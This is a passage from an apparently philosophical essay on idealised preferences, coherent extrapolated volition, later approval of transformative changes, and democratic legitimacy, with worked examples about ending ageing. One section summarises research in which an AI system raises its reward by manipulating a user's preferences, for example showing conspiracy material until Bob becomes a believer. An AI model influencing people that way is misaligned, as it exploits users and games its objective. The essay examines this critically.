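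- **Converges rather than diverges.** Where humanity's later decisions are unpredictable, the AI should keep the options open until people decide.
- **Wishes cohere rather than interfere.** The AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes support one another, taking account of how strong the wishes are as well as how many people have them.
- **Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated.** The procedure leaves out any desire that the person would not want it to count.
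- **Interpreted as we wish that interpreted.** The procedure can rewrite or replace itself.

The clause about the people we wish we were partly answers the worry about authority, because the murder goes against Fred's own ideals. But it also assumes that those ideals should take priority over his other desires. Carlsmith asks why a desire not to have another desire should automatically defeat it, when both belong to the same person. The clause could even make people worse. If Fred were ashamed of his mercy and admired ruthless men, becoming more like the man he wished to be would make him more dangerous to Steve.

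### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of how much to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he wouldn't want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. At a short distance, he would readily agree once it was explained. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the wish seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous.

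A policy of ending ageing shows how these distances differ. Like most of the Americans Pew surveyed in 2013, an imaginary woman named Ana doesn't want a treatment that would let her live to 120.

| Distance | What the extrapolated Ana wants | How Ana responds today |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Treatments that keep people healthy to 120 | Agrees, once she learns that the extra years would not be frail ones |
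| Medium | An end to ageing for everyone, with very few births | Understands the arguments and still says no |
| Long | A way of existing in which minds no longer have separate lives | Cannot tell what she would be agreeing to |

At the short distance Ana is in Fred's position. She always wanted good years, and was wrong about what the treatment offered.

At the medium distance her values have to change. Ana now thinks that a life needs an ending and that the old should make room for children. Her extrapolated self has spent decades among people who don't age, and regards death from old age much as Ana regards death from smallpox. Ana might be able to follow every step from her view to that one, but she hasn't taken them. She stops recognising the policy as hers at this distance, because an explanation is no longer enough to win her agreement. Most futures that would horrify people today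 are probably at this distance, since people have to understand something at least roughly before it can outrage them.

When an extrapolation goes far beyond what Ana wants now, she has no objection to overcome, because she doesn't know what the result would be. Her only connection to it could be her trust in the procedure. A longer extrapolation also gives mistakes more chances to build up. If each step independently had a 95% chance of being right, a ten-step extrapolation would be right at every step about 60% of the time, and a forty-step one about 13% of the time.

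Yudkowsky strictly limits how people may use such reasoning on each other. He thinks a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", the helper should accept his answer, because human predictions are too unreliable and people are too fond of interfering in others' lives for those others' own good. Yudkowsky allows exceptions, such as parents and children. He adds that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. His paper would therefore not support a government that ended ageing over Ana's objections on the grounds that she would approve after enough reflection.

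Yudkowsky doesn't apply the same limit to a superintelligent machine. He would not call it help if a genie warned Fred that his wish would kill him and then granted it because Fred insisted. But a machine should have more freedom than a politician only if it predicts people far better and has no urge to control them, and fallible humans would have to establish both before relying on it.

### Why distant selves may say "stop"

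Some of the paper's rules would limit what the most distant selves can do to present people. Distance, spread and muddle weaken a demand to do something much faster than they weaken a demand to stop something. For example, Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. He doesn't think this justifies filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably does justify preventing people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

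The AI would also need less agreement to keep humanity out of a narrow range of futures than to steer it into one. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that near-best futures make up a very narrow range, aiming for one requires the most agreement under this rule. In Ana's case, her distant selves could perhaps stop her generation from destroying all research on ageing, but they could not make her take the treatment. This protection is limited, because enough vetoes together can also force a particular future. If Ana's distant selves could block every way of life except one, the effect on her would be almost the same as if they had ordered her to adopt it.

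The procedure would also weigh how strong and clear each preference is, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but if a group's weight were its size times the strength of its preference, the minority would have to care more than six times as much, or more than three times as much if muddle halved the majority's weight. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, applies the idea to animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a rich future, so a small group who strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. Someone still has to decide how to compare the strength of different people's preferences, since there is no common unit for measuring Ana's attachment to a natural lifespan against her neighbour's fear of death.

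In the paper itself, Yudkowsky withdrew his support for making these rules part of the initial design. Two days after writing the first version, he decided that he had confused a procedure for asking what humanity wants with a description of a pleasant place to live. He reclassified the rules about agreement and influence as features of the pleasant place, which might appear in the initial procedure only if they didn't get in its way. He worried that if every change needed a compromise, people could hardly ever get rid of the requirement to compromise, so he thought a strong enough agreement among extrapolated selves should be able to rewrite the whole procedure. That may well be better engineering, but present people can't count on the protections, because their extrapolated selves could use the first revision to drop the rule that distant selves mostly say "stop".

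### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky is certain that something about the result would horrify people today, as in his later example of Franklin. He thinks that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and that some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. But running the procedure without looking at what it would do is also dangerous.

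His possible safeguard is a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge can't ask for changes, because that would give one person detailed control over everyone's future. If the answer is no, the programmers may try another reasonable definition of what humanity wants, but only about three definitions in all, because someone who went through sixteen looking for a result he liked would be choosing the result himself. Choosing among three gives them $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits of influence.

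Arbital illustrates the dilemma with ancient Greeks who build such a machine. If they look at its plans, they may be appalled that nobody in the future dies gloriously in battle, and cancel a good outcome. If they don't look, they may miss a fault that destroys the world. Limiting the judge to a single yes or no reduces the temptation to meddle, but doesn't help the judge tell a shocking improvement from a disaster. A judge chosen in 1800, for example, would have needed unusual views to approve of the year 2000.

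### Selfish majorities and other objections

Readers asked Yudkowsky why the AI should not give each person what that person's own extrapolated self wants. He answered that a collective procedure could later decide to let individuals go their own way, but a system of separate individual wishes could never rewrite the rules for how those individuals interact. Infants are another difficulty, because a six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to become an ordinary adult, and extrapolating from that mind alone might produce something very strange. One reader still worried that the majority could coerce people, and Yudkowsky conceded that his design is wrong if libertarianism is correct.

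If 80% of people, even after extrapolation, cared only about themselves, they might vote to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since no voter would suffer. Yudkowsky calls this a real possibility. He still refuses to write a bill of rights into the initial design, because he expects that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Under his proposal, the programmers may switch the machine off before the final decision, but they may not steer its decision.

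Arbital proposes a further check, in which the machine would separately extrapolate the wishes of the people who helped build it and use them to approve or reject the plan made for everyone. If the plan were rejected, the machine would start again, leaving out the parts of people's minds that would disregard everyone else if they had unchecked power. This might stop the torturers, but it gives the builders a veto that nobody else has, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view that they deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

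CEV is meant to express what people would think on reflection, but Yudkowsky doesn't claim that anyone who disagrees with it must be wrong. He says that it has no moral authority, that the prediction may be mistaken, and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match it. He sees it as emergency first aid for humanity until people have grown enough to govern themselves by voting directly. He also warns that people who argue with their own extrapolated volition risk talking themselves out of a good answer, which fits awkwardly with his claim that CEV has no moral authority. If CEV has no authority over Ana's opinions, its approval of a policy isn't enough to show her that she is wrong to oppose it.

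### Order of reflection and disagreement

The result may depend on the order in which people hear arguments as they reflect. Suppose, as a toy model, that Ana's view on some question is at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. She will hear one argument for 8 and one for 3. An argument moves her halfway towards its conclusion, but only if that conclusion is within 3 points of her present view. If she hears the argument for 8 first, she moves to 6.5 and then rejects the argument for 3, which is now too far from her view. If she hears the argument for 3 first, she moves to 4 and then rejects the argument for 8. Hearing both arguments again would widen the gap between these two outcomes.

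Yudkowsky's procedure would treat this as spread and leave the question open. That is sensible, but if spread is common on important moral questions, the procedure will leave unanswered many of the questions people most need answered.

Yudkowsky has some reasons to expect agreement. Many disputes depend on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which extrapolation should reduce. He also thinks hatreds tend to cancel out, since Israelis who hate Palestinians oppose Palestinians who hate Israelis, while people who wish everyone well reinforce each other. This may be true of goodwill in general, but two people can both love humanity and disagree completely about whether it should stop ageing. (MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflective people would all converge on the same view of what is best.)

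If people don't agree, Yudkowsky insists that the machine must not force an answer. It may have to report that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense, and shut down safely. Arbital's account of partial agreement is more hopeful. Nearly everyone would still want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but it should not interfere with pizza toppings, on which people might never agree. On this reading, CEV is better suited to protecting people from catastrophes than to choosing a strange future for them. For most of humanity to support such a future, people from very different cultures would have to reach the same medium-distance conclusion.

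### Who chooses the starting point

Someone must also decide whose wishes to include. Arbital includes everyone alive today, on the grounds that this is a simple and obvious group for people to settle on. Animals and the dead would count only if the extrapolated wishes of the living gave them a say. A commenter on the page replies that others could argue for including everyone who has ever lived, or future generations, or for giving more weight to people who have more influence now. The commenter adds that equal weights would take influence away from many powerful people, and calls this an odd way to prevent conflict.

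The rules for bargaining matter just as much. In one version of the parliament, a random member becomes dictator if the members can't agree. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing that this rule could hand the whole future to a tiny minority. Suppose 1% of members sincerely want to create a hell that is 100 times as bad as the others' heaven is good. If the talks fail, the expected value for everyone else is $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The 99% would do better to give the 1% all the resources in return for a promise not to build the hell.

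Yudkowsky tests whether a starting point is fair by asking what advice he would give terrorists who were building a superintelligence and honestly feared making a mistake, and then following that advice himself. He would tell them not to trust their present opinions and to include all of humanity, and he thinks they would tell him the same. This is a good argument against programming one's own creed into a superintelligence. But the terrorists accept the procedure because they expect humanity to embrace Islam on reflection, which Yudkowsky does not expect. They might no longer agree once they saw the result. Their agreement is also hypothetical, so it doesn't show that anyone has authorised the procedure. Yudkowsky admits that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision".

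The machine can't use extrapolated wisdom to choose the starting point either, because it needs a starting point before it can extrapolate anything. Yudkowsky proposes starting with changes that people can specify now, such as knowing more, then asking the improved versions of those people what wisdom is, and repeating the process. Each round takes the definition of wisdom further from anything people today have endorsed.

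### Starting from the reasons behind preferences

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) offer an alternative that stays closer to what people can check for themselves. They object that a ranking of outcomes records what people prefer but not why. Two people who put their careers ahead of their relationships look the same in such a ranking, even if one is ambitious and the other is giving in to social pressure. When a society turns against slavery, its rankings change, but they don't show whether the change was an improvement. Edelman and colleagues don't think idealising the rankings solves the problem, because someone has to use outside judgements to decide what "full information" is or which choices to exclude.

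One proposal is to use thick models of value, which record people's reasons and how those reasons support each other. If honesty conflicts with tact, for example, respect for the listener may explain when each should give way. This new value can then account for both old ones, so a person who adopts it has a reason to think the change improved her view.

Their main example is a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues called moral graph elicitation. A chatbot interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some people first say that ChatGPT should tell her not to, as the Bible says. The chatbot asks what they would consider when choosing a response, and some mention whether she has a chance to talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one such value to another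 in that situation would have become wiser. An algorithm combines these judgements to find the values that the group thinks are wisest. According to Edelman and colleagues, 89% of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

In Ana's case, an interviewer might find that she cares about being vigorous and about leaving room for her grandchildren, and that she thought living to 120 would mean neither. A policy of healthy lives and new places to live could serve both concerns, though she had never thought of it. She can check this result by judging whether the policy serves what she cares about. The method could reach a future without grandchildren only if people judged that giving up her concern for them was a step towards wisdom, and Ana could see that judgement and dispute it. Because the judges are people as they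 are now, the method is safer than CEV but also more conservative. For example, participants in Franklin's Philadelphia might well have called piety wiser than tolerance.

The method also involves choices that some participants could reject. It excludes slogans and anything people value only as a means, such as wealth. A devout person who values following scripture for its own sake, and not as a stand-in for good mentoring, could fairly complain that the interview had replaced her view with a milder one. People who agree that the process is a fair way to guide a chatbot's advice may still reject it as a way to decide whether humans should go on ageing. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as mostly theoretical so far and leave open whether moral graphs can work for larger and more diverse populations.

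## What later approval proves when the outcome changes people

A planner who distrusts predictions about what Ana would want on reflection could end ageing anyway and ask her forty years later whether she is glad. If she says yes, she may have been wrong earlier about what a long life would be like, and her approval corrects that mistake. But forty years among people who don't age will also have changed what she cares about, so the planner is relying on the approval of a person the plan produced.

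### The same opposition today, with different regrets

Suppose Ana is 40 and scores each outcome from 0 to 10. The table gives her scores today and at 80, when ageing has either continued or ended.

| Outcome | Ana today | Ana at 80, if ageing continued | Ana at 80, if ageing ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing continues | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Ageing ends | 3 | 3 | 8 |

Here she will approve of whichever outcome she gets, so her later approval can't decide between them. The planner can truthfully promise that she will be glad if ageing ends, and his opponents can truthfully promise the same if it continues.

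The outcome a person would be gladder about afterward is not always the better choice. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives the example of Mary, who has four children and is only just coping. A fifth would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, so she knows she shouldn't have one. Yet if she did, she would find the thought of that child not existing unbearable, whereas she would be only mildly glad to have stopped at four. She would be gladder about the worse choice because love produces stronger preferences than prudence does.

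Now suppose that only Ana's scores after a life with ageing are different:

| Outcome | Ana today | Ana at 80, if ageing continued | Ana at 80, if ageing ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing continues | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Ageing ends | 3 | 6 | 8 |

At 80, Ana wishes that ageing had ended, although she has never lived in a world without it. Her wish can't be a product of that change, so it is better evidence than the gladness of someone the change has shaped. Harman considers the principle that someone should act if she knows she will be glad if she does and will regret it if she doesn't, provided that both attitudes are reasonable and don't come from worse information. This principle fits Ana's case, and none of Harman's own examples refutes it.

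But she leaves open one way it could fail. Perhaps aversion can make it reasonable to regret a choice that was right, just as attachment can make it reasonable to be glad of a mistake. At 80, Ana may be afraid of dying. If that fear would make any sensible person wish for more time, even someone whose life was better for having an end, her regret doesn't show that she was wrong at 40. A government could also produce such regret on purpose by letting hospitals and care homes decay, which would make many more 80-year-olds wish that ageing had ended.

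### Glad of a worse choice

Harman starts with ordinary reasoning about whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She will be glad tomorrow if she works, so she concludes that she should. A fourteen-year-old could likewise conclude that she should conceive a baby now, because she would love the child and be glad it existed. Most people would call this a bad argument, even though the girl's later gladness would be reasonable and wouldn't depend on false information.

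Harman will be glad she worked because working was the better choice, whereas the young mother will be glad she didn't wait because she loves the particular child she had, even if waiting would have made her life go much better. It may make sense to treat a better-informed future self as an expert on what to believe, because the standard for beliefs is always truth. Preferences have no such fixed standard, because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom we love. That changes, so a preference can be reasonable after a choice and unreasonable before it.

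Harman lists some reasons a person should not rely on her predicted gladness. It might be unreasonable, or it might come from misleading evidence, from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify with the person she would otherwise have become. After a few decades of a new way of life, attachment will affect almost everyone's view of it, because their friends, children and characters will depend on it. Many people who exist only because a war brought their parents together are glad to exist, but few of them conclude that the war was a good idea.

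Harman's most disputed example concerns parents who could give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they refuse, they will come to love a son whose deafness has shaped his character, and he will probably value his life as it is. Harman thinks the implant would still have been better for him, so their later gladness is no reason to refuse it. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, doubts that a hearing life is better. She also thinks Harman is wrong to single out attachment, since someone choosing between working on a paper and seeing an old friend will be glad either way, though neither option would transform them. Howard thinks the mistake is to consider only the attitudes that would follow from one option, instead of comparing those that would follow from each.

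The disagreement matters for large social changes. If we ignore all gladness that comes from attachment, the approval of a new society's members will count for almost nothing. Howard's method keeps that evidence, but requires us to know how people would have felt had the change never happened, which we can't learn by asking once everyone in the society has changed.

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she couldn't have learned any other way and also changes what she cares about. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire, which can't be undone. Friends who have accepted say that it is wonderful and that no human could understand. They may be right, but they are judging by what they care about as vampires. Paul thinks nobody can make such a choice rationally by imagining beforehand how good the new life would be, and suggests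 asking instead whether one wants to discover what it is like.

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, replies that even if parenthood were transformative in this way, a woman could choose rationally by relying on what others tell her about its value. She also discusses the objection that parents are poor witnesses because they are glad their own children exist. That objection is harder to answer for an entire society than for parenthood, because people without children can at least describe the alternative.

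Richard Pettigrew offers a way to choose despite such changes. He treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group, and takes a weighted average of their scores. In a simplified version with two selves, Ana today has a weight of $w$, and the older Ana whom the choice would produce has a weight of $1-w$. In the first table, letting ageing continue scores $7w + 7(1-w) = 7$, and ending it scores $3w + 8(1-w) = 8 - 5w$. Ending ageing scores higher only if $w$ is below 0.2. In the second table, letting ageing continue scores only $4 + 3w$, so ending it scores higher whenever $w$ is below 0.5.

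This makes the second case clearly more favourable to change, but the result depends on how much weight each of Ana's selves gets. Pettigrew allows people to give more weight to selves who are more like them, so the more a future would change Ana, the less her later approval of it would count. The method also assumes that a score of 8 from one version of Ana means the same as an 8 from another.

### Preferring what is within reach

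Later approval is especially doubtful when a change has taken options away. Jon Elster based his account of adaptive preferences on the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He describes a person whose options shrink and who comes, without noticing, to prefer something she can still have.

Amartya Sen cited a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, conducted the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who did not think of themselves as malnourished until a government programme gave them information about malnutrition. Nussbaum distrusts such preferences partly because people have settled for too little, a judgment that requires a view about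 what people ought to have. Elster's account requires no such view because it concerns only how the preference arose.

Howard uses Elster's account to explain what is wrong in a story told by the journalist A. J. Liebling. An old circus clown recalled on television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically. The father could have predicted this gratitude. But however highly he valued clowning, he would have had to admit that broken legs left his son with far fewer options. The son's gratitude might therefore only be a way of making the best of what he had left, and the father could not rule that out.

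A future without ageing might have room for very few births. If its inhabitants said they had never much wanted children, their approval would be open to the same doubt as the clown's. Approval is more convincing when people keep their old options and gain new ones.

People's present opposition may also be an adaptation to having no alternative. Nobody has ever had the option of not ageing, so Ana's belief that a life needs an ending could be a considered view or sour grapes. Elster pointed out that if someone is free to do a thing and free not to do it, she can't want it merely because she has no choice. By that standard, Ana's preference for a natural lifespan would be most trustworthy if she kept it after the treatment became available and she could refuse it.

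### Gandhi and the pills

Large changes often happen in small steps, and people may approve of every step both before and after they take it. In one thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses. The person then offers him the same amount to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to kill by one percentage point. He accepts, because with 99% of his reluctance left he would still be a pacifist, and he could give the money to charity.

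Suppose at every stage Gandhi is willing to lose up to five more points of reluctance. The original Gandhi plans to stop at 95%. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already at 95%, and he is willing to go to 90%. After twenty rounds of five pills, he has $100 million and no reluctance to kill anybody.

Each version of Gandhi might not regret the pills he has just taken, even though the original would have refused to take all hundred. The original approves of the 95% Gandhi, who approves of the 90% one, but it doesn't follow that the original approves of the 90% one. Similarly, a society could approve every small reform in referendums held before and after it, and still reach an outcome that its original voters would have rejected.

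Gandhi can protect himself by setting a limit while he still cares about it. He might swear to take only five pills, or give his most valued possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The number five is arbitrary, but a limit he keeps will serve his present values better than deciding again before each pill.

The story is persuasive partly because readers already know that murder is wrong. Suppose instead that a slave trader takes pills that each make him one point less cruel. He too accepts every pill for the money and ends up as someone his first self would despise, but an oath to stop after five pills would have done harm by leaving him cruel. So the first chooser's values may not support the outcome even if every step was approved, and the outcome may be good even if it would horrify him. Anyone who sets a limit in advance risks stopping good changes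 along with bad ones.

### AI systems that influence preferences

Engineers face this problem in practice, because an AI system can satisfy people by changing what satisfies them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates them at first, so the first one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so every later one scores +100, and by the third the total is positive. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will therefore convert him, although the original Bob wouldn't want to see such material even if he became a believer. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with exactly the same numbers, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether Bob has learned something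 or been misled.

Relying on a person's initial preferences is also dangerous. In another of the paper's examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he became one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though his new preferences would score that life at −10 per step. And if Bob already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his preferences, it would act to keep him believing in them.

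Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria. One judges everything by a single privileged set of preferences, and they place Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition under it. They find that each criterion either risks rewarding unwanted influence or is far too cautious. The strictest allows an action only if every self the person could become likes it at least as much as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. Ending ageing fails in both of Ana's tables, because Ana today prefers that ageing continue. A rule like this excludes any future that people now oppose, even one they would bitterly regret missing.

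These examples assume that preferences really have changed, which can be hard to establish. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as number of dependants, years of life they would gain and past violent crimes. The analysis covered 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

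In the study by Keswani and colleagues, some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. A system learning from their choices should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell these cases apart from a record of choices alone and also need people's reasons. When people in a large poll change their answers at random, the changes mostly cancel out, so they could hardly explain a big swing in public approval. Random changes matter more when a planner or a machine has to determine whether one person has changed her mind.

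### Tests for an acceptable change

If we can't use scores to tell good changes from bad ones, we might be able to tell them apart by how they happened. Four tests seem promising, though each rules out only some bad cases.

| Test | A case it rules out | A case it can let through |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody manipulated the person | A patient whose psychiatrist implants a belief | Gandhi, who takes the pills freely |
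| She still approves when she knows how the change happened | A convert who would be appalled to learn of the treatment | The clown, who knows what his father did |
| She can go back | The vampires | A believer like Bob, who could stop reading but doesn't want to |
| People who have seen both worlds approve | A society that only its own members admire | A change whose harm takes decades to appear |

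John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist using a treatment such as shock therapy to make a patient abandon a philosophical belief. He thought the patient's later approval would be irrelevant to whether the treatment was justified. Howard thinks this dismisses later approval too quickly, because all values have causes. A child forced to take piano lessons may come to love music, and her reasons for being glad of the lessons are then her own, even though the lessons produced them. The test must therefore distinguish a treatment that implants approval from an experience that gives someone reasons to approve, and many real changes do some of both.

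Going back is also harder for a society than for an individual. If ageing ends, Ana can refuse the treatment, but she can't return to a world where her friends grow old with her. The right to return is also of little use if the change has removed the wish to use it. One solution might be to require people to live the old way again for a while before they decide, as long as the old way still exists.

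In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) combine several such conditions into five limits on how AI systems may change people:

- A system shouldn't set a person's immediate wants too strongly against her deeper values.
- She should be content with how things went, judged by the preferences she ends up with.
- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed otherwise.
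- Her factual beliefs should not become less accurate.
- When it is unclear what she wants, the system should keep her options open.

Judging by final preferences alone would permit what happened to Bob, so a limit on how far preferences may move is important. In Gandhi's case, limiting the speed of change would achieve little because each pill has such a small effect, but limiting the total change would work like his oath. But it would also stop the slave trader from improving. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge a similar problem when they say that comparing people with how they would otherwise have developed works badly if their existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination. They also say that their limits rest on normative choices, including how much change to allow, and the framework makes those choices visible without settling them.

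### Ten thousand visitors

John Stuart Mill thought that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, applied a similar idea to whole societies in a question on the forecasting site Manifold, *Will Earth be a utopia for humans in the year 2100?* He imagined ten thousand randomly chosen adults from 2023 spending a year in the society of 2100, then returning home and answering an anonymous survey. The society would count as a utopia if at least four-fifths of respondents agreed that it had all nine listed features, including satisfied inhabitants, hardly any involuntary death or disease, safe control over one's own mind, and open debate even about whether the society has failed.

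The design avoids some of the problems with later approval. The visitors' families and careers are in 2023, so they have far less reason than the inhabitants to be attached to the new world. A year also gives them time to get over their first shock. They can explore freely and ask questions without anyone deceiving them, and they answer only once they are home. But the survey counts only those who reply. If 4,000 unhappy visitors ignored it, 4,800 approvals from the other 6,000 would be enough, even though they came from less than half of everyone who went.

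A larger limitation is that the visitors report only whether nine features chosen by Barnett were present, not whether they approve of the society. A devout visitor could agree that the inhabitants were free, healthy and happy but still think their way of life an abomination, and her disapproval wouldn't count.

The survey could instead ask whether the future was better than home. Sobel's worry about comparing lives would then apply, since a year as a guest may not show a visitor what life there is like for people who grew up there. Sending visitors in both directions would help. If visitors from 2023 and visitors from 2100 both preferred the later society, their answers would resemble Ana's second table, in which even the people who never changed wish they had. If each group preferred its own time, the answers would resemble her first table, and the vote would not settle the question.

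Nobody can hold such a vote before the future exists. Manifold's question avoids this problem by letting whoever settles it estimate how the visitors would have answered, if necessary by simulating people from 2023. Using the test in advance therefore requires someone to predict what people would think under conditions they have never experienced, which is also the main difficulty with idealised preferences. A small community that adopted the new way of life early could receive real visitors, but a village without ageing would show them little about a world without ageing.

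## Whether a plan can be legitimate when most people oppose its outcome

The visitors' vote might show which society people preferred, but it wouldn't show who had the right to bring that society about. Imagine an island state with 100 citizens. Pollsters ask them about a plan to end ageing for everyone and allow very few births. Ana and 64 others oppose it, and 35 support it. The plan goes ahead anyway, and nobody can reverse it. This could have happened in four ways:

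1. A party published the plan in its programme, won a fair election and carried the programme out.
2. In a referendum, 80 citizens voted to let a commission study ageing for ten years and then decide for everyone. They didn't know what it would decide.
3. A company put the treatment in the water supply without asking anyone.
4. Unelected officials predicted that 70 citizens would support the plan if they were better informed, and acted on the prediction.

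The poll and the outcome are the same each time, yet most people would judge the party and the company very differently.

A party can win with a plan that 65 of 100 citizens oppose, because elections bundle issues together. Suppose its programme has three proposals, each with 35 supporters and 65 opponents, and citizens vote for the party if they like at least two of them. If 51 citizens like exactly two and the other 49 like at most one, the party wins by 51 to 49. The example only just works, since 51 citizens liking two proposals each account for 102 of the 105 expressions of support. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox.

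### Fair procedures and good results

Pure proceduralists hold that a decision is legitimate if a fair procedure produced it, whatever the decision is. On this view the party acted legitimately, and so did the commission if its own procedures were fair. The company and the officials did not, because they gave citizens no say. The poll is irrelevant, since polling isn't how the island makes decisions. The view is attractive where people will never agree about the outcome. But it would also count a fair vote to enslave ten citizens as legitimate, so most people who like the view add limits to it.

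Instrumentalists regard procedures as tools for getting good results. González-Ricoy, in *Democratic Legitimacy and the Paradox of Persisting Opposition*, quotes the philosopher Richard Arneson, who thinks that anyone who can carry out the correct policy should do so even if not everyone affected agrees. On this view, if ending ageing is good enough, the company did nothing wrong. An instrumentalist might still condemn what it did because people who learn that a company can secretly medicate them will trust each other less.

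Joseph Raz's account of authority gives the officials a more respectable defence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A good doctor has this sort of authority over a patient's diet. The officials would say they have the same sort of authority over Ana.

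Strange futures are a hard case for this defence because it is so difficult to know whether the result is good. Prendergast (2023), in *Political Legitimacy as Grounded in the Wills of Citizens*, discusses an example from the philosopher Fabienne Peter. Suppose the British Parliament had cancelled Brexit through a series of haphazard votes, and this happened to be right, though nobody could have known it. Peter denies that the decision would have been legitimate, because legitimacy is supposed to settle what to do, and a fact that nobody has access to can't settle that. She thinks that decision-makers should follow anyone whose beliefs about what to do are well enough justified, and that where there is no such person, the wills of citizens should decide. She concedes that there is no such person for most political decisions. Finding one is presumably even less likely when the decision is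 about the shape of society in 300 years, so although Peter puts expertise first, her view would probably leave the island's question to its citizens.

### The outvoted democrat

In 1962 the philosopher Richard Wollheim described a puzzle about people who lose votes. Adapted to the island, it goes like this:

1. Ana believes that ageing should continue.
2. She is a democrat, so she believes the island should do what its democratic procedure selects.
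3. The procedure has selected the end of ageing.
4. So she also believes that the island should end ageing.

Wollheim's puzzle was about majority voting. González-Ricoy points out that it arises for any procedure a person accepts, including decisions by experts, lottery or the Pope, so it also arises for the party's programme and the commission.

Ana could escape the puzzle by changing her mind to match the result, as if her wish for ageing to continue had always depended on others agreeing. González-Ricoy compares this to a woman at a restaurant who distrusts her own taste and votes for the dish she thinks her friends will choose. This works for her, but if all her friends did the same, there would be no majority to follow. Most real voters also go on thinking the winners are wrong rather than changing their minds. Ana could instead treat democracy as a mere tool and drop it when she thinks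 the result is wrong. She would then no longer face the puzzle, but it is doubtful that she would still be a democrat.

González-Ricoy argues that she can hold both beliefs because they answer different questions. "Ageing should continue" answers what the best policy is. "The island should end ageing" answers what the island should do given that its citizens follow a common authority. He thinks some Egyptians reasoned this way in 2013, when the army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi. One demonstrator in Cairo said the protests had nothing to do with Morsi and were about the polls and democracy.

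So all 65 opponents could consistently regard the plan as legitimate. As for whether they should, González-Ricoy gives three reasons to accept a democratic result one thinks unjust. First, people disagree reasonably and still need a common course of action. Second, overriding them for their own good is paternalistic. Third, a people has some right to make its own mistakes, particularly in choices that shape what kind of community it is, because what is best for it depends partly on whether it made the choice itself.

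These reasons are stronger if the islanders voted on ageing itself than if the plan was one line in an election programme. In the second case, Ana could fairly say that the election settled who would govern and that nobody asked the islanders to decide whether to go on having children. González-Ricoy also accepts that respect for a vote can give way when the voters were misinformed, when their mistake is morally too serious, or when it falls on people with no say, such as children. He leaves aside decisions that affect outsiders, such as those about wars and greenhouse emissions, and a plan for humanity's future might affect more outsiders than any of those.

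### Acceptability and control

David Estlund thinks that a procedure's tendency to reach good decisions matters, but that being right about politics doesn't entitle anyone to rule. People who want to rule others need a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. "Qualified" is meant to exclude mad or vicious views, so a racist's refusal doesn't defeat a justification. Reasonable people disagree about who is wise, so rule by a wise few fails this test, even if they really are wise. Estlund thinks democracy passes, and that it is the most reliable procedure that does.

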